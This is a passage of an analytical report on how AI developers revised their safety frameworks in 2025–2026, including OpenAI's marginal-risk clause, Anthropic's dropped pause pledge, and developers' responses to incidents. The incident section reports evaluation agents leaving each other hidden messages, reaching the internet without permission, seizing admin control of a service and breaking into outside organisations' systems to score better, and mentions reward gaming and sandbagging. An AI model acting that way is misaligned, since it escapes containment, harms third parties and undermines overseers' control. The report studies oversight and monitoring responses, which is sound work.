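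Zhu also had no access to the developers' work, so the study compares rules with summaries of rules and can't show a gap between rules and practice. The high share of changes that weakened rules fits normalisation of deviance better than decoupling, since a company that ignores its rules has no need to rewrite them. It fits ordinary learning just as well, because the first frameworks dealt with dangers that no model yet posed and some of their promises were probably unworkable.

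### How reliable is the coding?

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, helped with the first pass, and Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of the rest. The same model then repeated the coding three times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined all 249 rows where any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes, and fresh copies of the model blindly recoded those rows. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

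These two models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had materially changed and in which direction. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was at least 0.92 for both questions. It was only about 0.6 for whether the developer had announced a change, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. The contrast between 70% and 52% depends on this distinction, so it is much less reliable than the finding that most changes were weakenings.

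The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, mainly because about 80 changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

The models that coded the policy changes all came from Anthropic, one of the companies studied. The coding doesn't seem to favour Anthropic, since 88% of the changes to its existing commitments were coded as weakenings, the second-highest share after OpenAI's 94%. But the models are related and used rules that Zhu wrote, so their agreement mostly shows that the rules are clear enough to follow. Repeating the coding would be a better test, and Zhu has released the data so that other people can do this.

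### What Google DeepMind and xAI took out

One of Google DeepMind's capability thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, set the threshold at a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, changed this to a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

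Besides removing the number, the company weakened the threshold by removing the fixed baseline and the word "can". Suppose AI progress ran at a speed of 1 from 2020 to 2024, rose to 1.5 in 2025 and reached 2.1 in 2026. Under the old wording, 2.1 is more than double the baseline. Under the new wording, somebody could compare 2026 with 2025, find an increase of 40%, and argue that this isn't substantial. Without "can", the threshold also appears to apply only once the acceleration has happened, whereas the old one covered a model that was capable of causing it.

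Zhu's rules treat the loss of an example as immaterial if the rule itself stands, which could justify dropping "e.g. 2x", but the baseline and the word "can" were part of the rule. A better defence is that there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI progress, so the number offered false precision. OpenAI nevertheless included a number in its framework that year. Its Critical threshold for self-improvement is met if a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Five times faster is a much laxer threshold than twice as fast, but outsiders could at least see if OpenAI changed it.

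Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu counts the vaguer wording of one threshold as a partly announced change, because readers would know to check the thresholds but would hardly expect one to be less precise.

Stelling and colleagues found more changes of this kind between the same two versions. Google DeepMind had promised that it "will" update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) after red-teaming and new analysis of threats. In the later version, it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. The company also replaced a list of the evidence it would monitor after a release with the phrase "post-market monitoring", and three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". The later version also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding on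 a release. However, the next revision, in April 2026, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

Much of the loosening in xAI's safety framework came from changing what the company would do to what it "may" do. Stelling and colleagues compared the draft of February 2025 with the version xAI adopted in August. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside red-teamers test its safeguards. In August, it wrote that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. It also changed a commitment to immediately notify law enforcement to "we may notify". Zhu found that the same revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 17. In June 2026, xAI replaced a numerical limit on the rate of dishonest answers in a test called MASK with a general statement about acceptable risk.

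Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public documents, or drop a commitment because it proved badly designed. Outsiders can't tell whether either has happened unless the company explains the change. Anthropic's version 3.0 has one advantage over the xAI revisions because it gives reasons that readers can dispute.

### OpenAI's version 2

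OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 under new criteria. It now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also said that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it did not explain how the categories it left out fail the criteria. Persuasion could fail the last criterion if a society can recover from an influence campaign, but it seems measurable, since OpenAI had been scoring models on it.

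Other changes widened the framework's scope in some places and narrowed it in others. OpenAI made self-improvement a tracked category of its own. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a new list of "research categories", which it studies without attaching the same thresholds and safeguards. That list also includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Stelling and colleagues note that the original framework promised a workstream dedicated to finding new kinds of risk and described its categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive". They found no equivalent commitment in the new framework.

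Version 2 also contains a footnote about models that OpenAI makes by shrinking or further training an existing model. If the existing model was below the High threshold, the new one ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe it has become significantly more capable. Zhu codes the footnote as a silent weakening. The exemption may be a sensible way to avoid repeating tests, but fine-tuning can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed, and a company that doesn't test the new model is less likely to find evidence that it has become more capable.

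### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The most direct link between competition and safety in OpenAI's framework is a section called "Marginal risk". It covers the case in which another developer releases a system that OpenAI would rate High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival did this.
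- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues in its defence that its own safeguards can do less to keep the world safe once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. It presents the last condition as a way to avoid "a race to the bottom". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a commercial disadvantage if less careful competitors go ahead.

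The conditions are stricter than they might have been, but OpenAI could keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's and still increase the overall risk. Suppose the rival's safeguards fail against 40% of attackers and OpenAI's fail against 5%, and that the failures are independent. An attacker who tries both models succeeds 43% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.95). If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they fail 30% of the time, they are still better than the rival's, but the attacker now succeeds 58% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). The overall risk stays at 40% only if everyone who gets past OpenAI's safeguards could have got past the rival's anyway. To satisfy the second condition, OpenAI would have to know how much the failures overlap, and it can't inspect a rival's safeguards from the inside.

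OpenAI's fourth condition slows the industry-wide weakening of standards that Stelling and colleagues warn about, but it does not set a minimum standard. If every company adopted the same clause, each could lower its standards to just above those of the least careful developer, much as the most reckless player sets the limit in Polborn's model. Other companies have used relative standards too. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's threshold applied only to models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

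Another part of OpenAI's framework has received less attention. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' safeguards. This part does not mention the four conditions. OpenAI may intend them to apply in both places, but on a literal reading a rival's weak safeguards could influence an ordinary release decision without any public acknowledgement. The definitions of dangerous capability are better protected from rivals' behavior. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons, for example, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, which no rival's launch can change.

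OpenAI disclosed the clause in its announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which gives all four conditions. Zhu codes the clause as an announced weakening. The change log, however, refers to "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another developer releases a dangerous system, and does not mention that OpenAI could lower its own requirements.

OpenAI's rules require it to disclose publicly any use of the clause. GPT-6 Astra was an obvious occasion to use it, but OpenAI announced stronger safeguard requirements when it designated the model Critical. This one case doesn't show whether OpenAI has relied on the clause for less prominent models, and an undisclosed use would be very hard to detect from outside.

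### Did competition cause the changes?

Zhu's study doesn't connect revisions with rivals' releases, so it can't show whether competition made developers loosen their commitments. OpenAI's version 2 seems to fit the pattern Barkett and colleagues would expect, in which permissive changes follow a competitive event. It appeared on 15 April 2025, three weeks after Google took the lead on Epoch AI's index. But the lead changed about every seven weeks, so a revision published on a random day would have had roughly a three-in-seven chance of coming that soon after a change. A convincing test would need many more revisions.

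xAI's case involves its own model. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them, according to Stelling and colleagues. The company may have removed the thresholds because they had become inconvenient. It may also have concluded that it had set them too low, which is the kind of mistake a draft is meant to expose. Since xAI gave no explanation, the sequence of events is all that outsiders have.

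Legislation has not obviously changed the pattern. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially modifying a framework. The European Union's code of practice calls for a change log that explains how and why a framework changed. Among the revisions Zhu traced that came with an account, the strict silent rate was 60% in the three from before 2026 and 67% in the five since then. Eight revisions by different companies can't establish a trend. However, a company can satisfy both rules with a general explanation, so Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. In May 2026, OpenAI promised to publish a change log with justifications for its separate legal-compliance framework, but this is less than the list Zhu proposes. Anthropic already keeps a change log for its equivalent document, but it has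 withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody can check the log against them.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later OpenAI designated Astra Critical under the existing framework. Zhu's list of public versions, compiled around that time, contains no successor to the 2025 text. "Expect to" is only the second rung on Zhu's ladder, so OpenAI did not break a firm promise, but Astra reached the Critical level before the update that OpenAI had expected to make first. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI says that much of the framework dates back to 2023 and that the changes were not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach.

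## Did Anthropic narrow its aims when it dropped its pledge to pause?

OpenAI's clause on marginal risk lets the company lower its safeguards after a rival has released a dangerous model. In February 2026, before any rival had released such a model, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to stop training or releasing models that it could not make safe enough, and it gave competition as a main reason. Few developers have explained a weaker commitment at such length, so this is an unusually good case for studying how competition affects a company's aims.

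### The old pledge and its exits

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the policy was the first safety framework from any AI developer, and eleven companies have since adopted something similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The safeguards came in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model was about to need a higher tier and the safeguards weren't ready.

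The pledge always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, and it said it would press the US government to act.

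Anthropic had also adjusted some rules when they became inconvenient. In the policy history on its website, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of tests in 2024 came three days after the deadline. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and activated ASL-3 that same month. It argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's refusals, and that a few employees capable of stealing the model added little to it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as the requirement was about to apply.

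### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model now appears only among its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

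Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, which it describes in an appendix about competitors. Both involve "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as able to produce in one year as much AI progress as two years brought at the 2018–2024 rate.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises for a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
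| Strong evidence that every rival with one, or close to one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A rival is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from what the appendix leaves out. It describes the most likely situation, because leads on Epoch AI's index are usually short and developers know little about each other's safeguards. Either promise applies only if Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence, so Anthropic is free to continue when in doubt.

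In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. The company policy in the first row of the table comes close to making this a rule.

Anthropic added two kinds of document in return. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from all its released models and from internal models that add significant risk. Anthropic must also explain in the report why the benefits justify going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must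 also approve the report. The Trust is a group that has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors.

### The argument from competition

Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

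Anthropic's argument resembles the one in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where no company gains by stopping alone even though all would gain by stopping together. But it also requires that the world be safer with Anthropic near the front of AI development. The company has an obvious interest in believing that, and a policy document can't establish it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that a slowdown might be right if Anthropic could count on the other developers to do the same, but he thinks some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would alarm anybody. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from weapons was low. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company that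 paused during such a long period of uncertainty would look deluded and help its rivals raise money. Williams and Freund, by contrast, think a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted governments to address the collective action problem. Nobody has tried a pause under those conditions, so both sides are guessing how politicians would react.

The collective-action argument holds only if Anthropic has rivals. Anthropic says competition is why it no longer promises to unilaterally keep its models' absolute risk low.

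That doesn't mean a particular launch caused the change. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and says it was not a response to any recent danger or political setback. The pressure he describes was constant. His account counts against the pattern that Barkett and colleagues associate with normalised deviance, in which developers loosen their safety policies after competitive events.

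### Can a strict rule narrow attention?

Karnofsky's other main argument is that the old commitments distorted Anthropic's safety work, and he gives three examples. This argument would apply even to a company without rivals.

- **Security.** The ASL-3 standard concentrated effort on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and especially on limiting how much data could leave the company's systems. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a sensible bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.
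- **Misuse.** The policy drove Anthropic to make its models very hard to trick into helping with certain weapons. He believes it would not have managed this otherwise, but is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort it took.
- **Risk assessment.** Staff knew that declaring a model past one of the next thresholds could force a pause of months or years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic reached any unreasonable conclusions as a result.

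If he is right, a fixed rule can narrow attention much as a rival can, because staff do what the rule measures and neglect what it leaves out. Karnofsky is hardly a neutral witness, since he designed the replacement and is married to Anthropic's president. But parts of his account are awkward for the company, and it is supported by an older document, in which Anthropic explained why it lengthened its testing interval in 2024. The three-month deadline, it said, had made teams run frequent tests instead of more thorough ones. In terms of the earlier example with 60 person-weeks, the deadline kept testing on schedule but made it less thorough.

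His examples don't all justify the same remedy. The first two are complaints about which safeguards the policy specified. Anthropic could have specified better ones, or left the choice to its security staff, and still promised to pause if the result wasn't good enough. Only the pressure on risk assessment comes from the threat of a pause. When applying a rule would have serious consequences for people, they are tempted to decide that it doesn't apply, so the decision is usually given to someone else. Anthropic could have given it to an outside assessor. Karnofsky points out, though, that no suitable organisation had much experience of the work, and that an unfair verdict based on secret information would be hard to rebut in public.

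Karnofsky's account of the timing presents a further difficulty. He says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no way to meet the matching requirements in that time without pausing or something close to it. So Anthropic removed the pledge when it was beginning to look hard to keep. Karnofsky saw that as a reason to act early and openly instead of at the last moment, but a sceptic could take the same timing to mean that the pledge lasted only while it was easy to keep.

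### Broken promise or overdue honesty

Critics' first complaint is that the change broke promises. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on those promises in important decisions. Others recall Anthropic employees telling them, repeatedly and explicitly, that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky agrees that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it, though he says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. The policy's text partly supports each side. The escape clause was in the footnotes, but it described a response to a reckless competitor, and a reader would not have inferred that Anthropic might drop the pledge before such a competitor appeared.

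They also object that the new test depends on Anthropic's opinion of its own lead. The company decides whether a rival is close, whether that rival's safeguards are strong and whether its own argument is good enough. It judged its own models under the old policy too, but Williams and Freund explain that it used to begin from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals were careless. Now it begins from a lower level and adds protection if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might give the same result when everyone has good information, but when information is poor, the default is now to go ahead rather than to be cautious.

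The third worry is that other companies will imitate Anthropic. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and if the company best known for such frameworks calls a unilateral pause unrealistic, the others have less reason to promise one. They may copy the weaker commitments without the reports and roadmaps. Karnofsky hopes they will copy both, and doubts that such a policy would have slowed any leading developer much anyway. It is too early to attribute any other company's revision to Anthropic's.

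Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options for a company that can't meet its own requirements. It can pause and fall behind. It can invoke the escape clause, which gives it an incentive to argue that it adds little to the risk even when that isn't true. Or it can drop the pledge, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but this bothers them less because they never expected the company to pause.

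They also argue that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should campaign harder for regulation if only regulation can solve the collective action problem. It has since done more of this. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for legal obligations on large developers, and The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Warns AI May Soon Build Itself, Calls for Global Pause Mechanism* (2026) reports that it also called for a coordinated way to slow or pause frontier development. Anthropic gives up less by making such appeals than it would by pausing, but one would expect them from a company that believes its own argument.

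### Scope, depth, standard and horizon in version 3.0

Anthropic lowered the standard for what it would have to do in future but kept the safeguards already in use. It moved the strictest security requirement into its advice to the industry and raised the threshold at which models that do AI research call for extra measures. Under the old policy, if a model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to argue that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a far higher one. There is some evidence for an innocent explanation, because Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk that the new model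 might sabotage its work, and published it on 10 February.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic now plans less far ahead. It used to name requirements for two levels beyond its current models and now does so for only one, so on paper its horizon has shortened. But it had never clearly defined the higher levels, and a vague promise about a distant model may be less useful than a concrete goal for this year. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported meeting two Roadmap goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which is easier than completing them, and the other was to finish an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. This looks more like trading distant aims for near ones than losing foresight.

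Anthropic widened its policy in some areas and narrowed it in others. It added sabotage by AI models in sensitive settings and extended its reporting to internal models. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons and stopped mentioning cyber operations, and it explained neither change. Cyberattack had never been a formal category in the policy, only an ability under "active assessment". Still, leaving out cyber operations looks worse now that Anthropic has disclosed, in the same year, that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. The company says that the policy covers only the most catastrophic risks and that other policies deal with the rest.

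Only the depth of the reporting clearly improved. A Risk Report must connect test results, safeguards and threats in a single argument, and review how accurate the previous report's descriptions turned out to be. The weakness is outside review, which is required only when a report both covers a highly capable model and omits information a safety researcher would need.

Zhu found that weakened commitments far outnumbered strengthened ones, but that comparison measures what Anthropic is bound to do. The new reports show something closer to what Anthropic does, so a count of weakened commitments isn't enough to settle how these changes balance.

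### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, when it issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). None of these revisions restored the pledge to pause, and the table of promises about rivals is essentially unchanged.

In April Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it. It paused new releases in November, and its chief executive said no particular risk had forced the decision, so the pause is good evidence that the company was still willing to stop. The pause doesn't replace the pledge, because outsiders could not have predicted it or insisted on it, and a pledge matters most when the company would rather continue.

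In version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, but other changes reduced scrutiny. Version 3.0 required "separate" internal reviewers for each Risk Report, while version 3.4 requires only comprehensive internal feedback. Anthropic had also promised to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises this for at least 200 employees and gives everyone else a lightly redacted copy. There is a security case for this change, because some of the material is sensitive and the company is growing. But Anthropic had presented wide staff access as a check on what it cut from the public version.

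Anthropic also changed its definition of a highly capable model, on which its promises to delay depend. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Suppose that earlier pace multiplied the effective scale of models by nine each year. Doubling it would mean multiplying scale by 81 in a year, which is two years' growth in one. If progress without AI would have slowed to three times a year and AI brings it back to nine, AI has doubled the pace relative to what would have happened, but the threshold isn't met. Anthropic acknowledges this and argues that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, not AI making up for a slowdown elsewhere. That reasoning is coherent, but it means a company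 could depend heavily on its models for research without triggering either promise.

### What the Risk Reports have shown

METR examined one section of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. The report relied on a small staff survey, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. The report was therefore less rigorous than the policy implies, but METR could show this only because Anthropic had published its reasoning and shared confidential material.

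The 186-page second report came out in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. The company said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to an article carried by Webull.

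Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid once a bad finding no longer forced a pause. A higher rating and an admission of doubt fit that prediction, but they are a weak test of it, because a rating of "low" doesn't require the company to do anything new. A better test would be a report in which Anthropic rated a risk as high while a valuable model was waiting for release.

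The most serious disclosure concerns both the old policy and the new one. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. These filters were a central part of ASL-3, which Karnofsky presents as the old policy's main success. The pledge to pause was still in force for about nine of the eleven months, but it had not ensured that the safeguard was on everywhere. Anthropic publicly disclosed the gap in a report that version 3.0 required, although it might well have done so under the old rules too.

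The August report describes the company as of 15 July, so it omits Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later that month. It does cover an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, which few developers would mention. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Trust could have asked for an outside review but did not, and thinks it should next time.

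## What do developers do in the weeks after an incident?

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began to discover that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. This was eight days after the end of the period covered by its August Risk Report. OpenAI had just announced a break-in by its own models. Both companies then stopped some of their work, changed how they trained and tested models, and published long accounts of what they had done. Those weeks are an unusually good test of whether an incident narrows a developer's safety aims, though most of the evidence comes from the two developers.

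### The incidents

OpenAI's incident happened during ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, using software tools on their own for long stretches, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full capabilities. It intended each agent to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents instead left each other messages in an internal service, got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They were trying to do better on the test. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with its safeguards on, played a smaller part.

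OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and got into the real systems of three organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Somebody had accidentally left another company's test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it.

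### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had behaved like this before. The company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that it could continue.

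On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they had been using for messages. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and reported a flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

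OpenAI's short response in early July looks narrower than anything it did later that summer. The responders repaired the faults they had found, which is the work security teams practise most. OpenAI then resumed testing before it understood what the agents' behaviour meant for containment. There is no public evidence that a rival or a launch date hurried the restart. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, but other responders had identified it eight days earlier, and one team had seen signs of it in May. This resembles structural secrecy. Threat rigidity fits less well, because nobody seems to have been alarmed.

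The warnings are also better evidence of normalised deviance than the attack itself, because staff saw smaller breaches and let the work continue. The June decision may have an innocent explanation, since models are supposed to attack software in ExploitGym and staff who noticed hacking could reasonably have assumed it was part of the test. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether anyone had come to regard such breaches as routine.

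In two documents published on 26 August, OpenAI judged these decisions slightly differently. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have".

### What the companies changed

OpenAI greatly broadened its response on 20 July, when it found evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Several measures concern reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for succeeding. The table covers both companies up to 31 August. The last column applies the four dimensions of narrowing, which neither company uses.

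| Date in 2026 | Measure | Effect on safety aims |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | OpenAI stops ExploitGym and pauses research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use online tools | Less depth for a time, higher standard for restarting |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces stricter controls on its infrastructure, "at the cost of research velocity", and regular briefings for a board committee | Higher standard |
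| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the model behind most of the attack and models derived from it | Higher standard, less chance to study the model |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | Higher standard |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI holds its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Higher standard |
| By 18 August | OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Wider scope, more depth |
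| 26 August | OpenAI plans alignment tests for internal models it won't release, and audits for unfamiliar kinds of failure | Wider scope, longer horizon |
| From 23 July | Anthropic halts cyber evaluations | Less depth for a time |
| From 23 July | Anthropic reviews past evaluation runs | More depth |
| By 31 August | Anthropic pauses higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks | Higher standard |
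| By 31 August | Anthropic starts blocking escape attempts in real time and monitors most other internal use of agents | Wider scope |
| By 31 August | Anthropic asks outside testers to isolate their tests, check that tasks are solvable, state the limits in every prompt and monitor runs live | Higher standard |
| 31 August | Anthropic publishes research on how cheating during training can lead to worse behaviour | More depth, longer horizon |

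OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training did not stop its other research or its work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". The company announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which mentions great cost and delays to research but gives no figures.

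OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. In its August announcements, OpenAI didn't specify what evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't judge from them whether the company met the standard it had in mind.

OpenAI's new rule for alarms may matter more than either delay. In June, the staff on call let a suspicious run continue. Under the new rule, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof is now on whoever wants to continue, whereas before the *Challenger* launch NASA put it on the engineers who wanted to stop. The rule also lets staff on duty stop an experiment without waiting for executives. Threat rigidity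 predicts the opposite, that control moves upwards, and OpenAI did centralise its incident procedures. The rule will be hard to keep if there are many false alarms.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models being monitored. The Next Web's account reads as if the figure were 20% of the company's total computing power, which would be a larger amount. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used hindsight to make the monitors better at spotting the behaviour seen in this incident, so an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

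### The engineers Anthropic had already moved

Anthropic's transfer of 150 product engineers to security wasn't a response to the break-ins it discovered in July. According to its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the transfer came out of a company-wide effort that began in early April, more than three months before the discoveries. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* nevertheless presents the transfer as news from the August post.

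Anthropic's security effort in April is useful evidence of what a concentrated safety effort can miss. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers from training to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. This doesn't appear to have taken staff from other safety work. Yet Anthropic's models were getting into other people's systems through a test environment it did not control. The earliest break-in happened that same month, and Anthropic didn't notice it until July. The company had strengthened its own systems, but it admits that its security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations.

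Anthropic had also frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April. It had been producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, and that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the ones that occurred. So a developer can slow down to improve its training without a public scare, although Anthropic had private warnings, such as in February, when it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards.

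### Did attention narrow?

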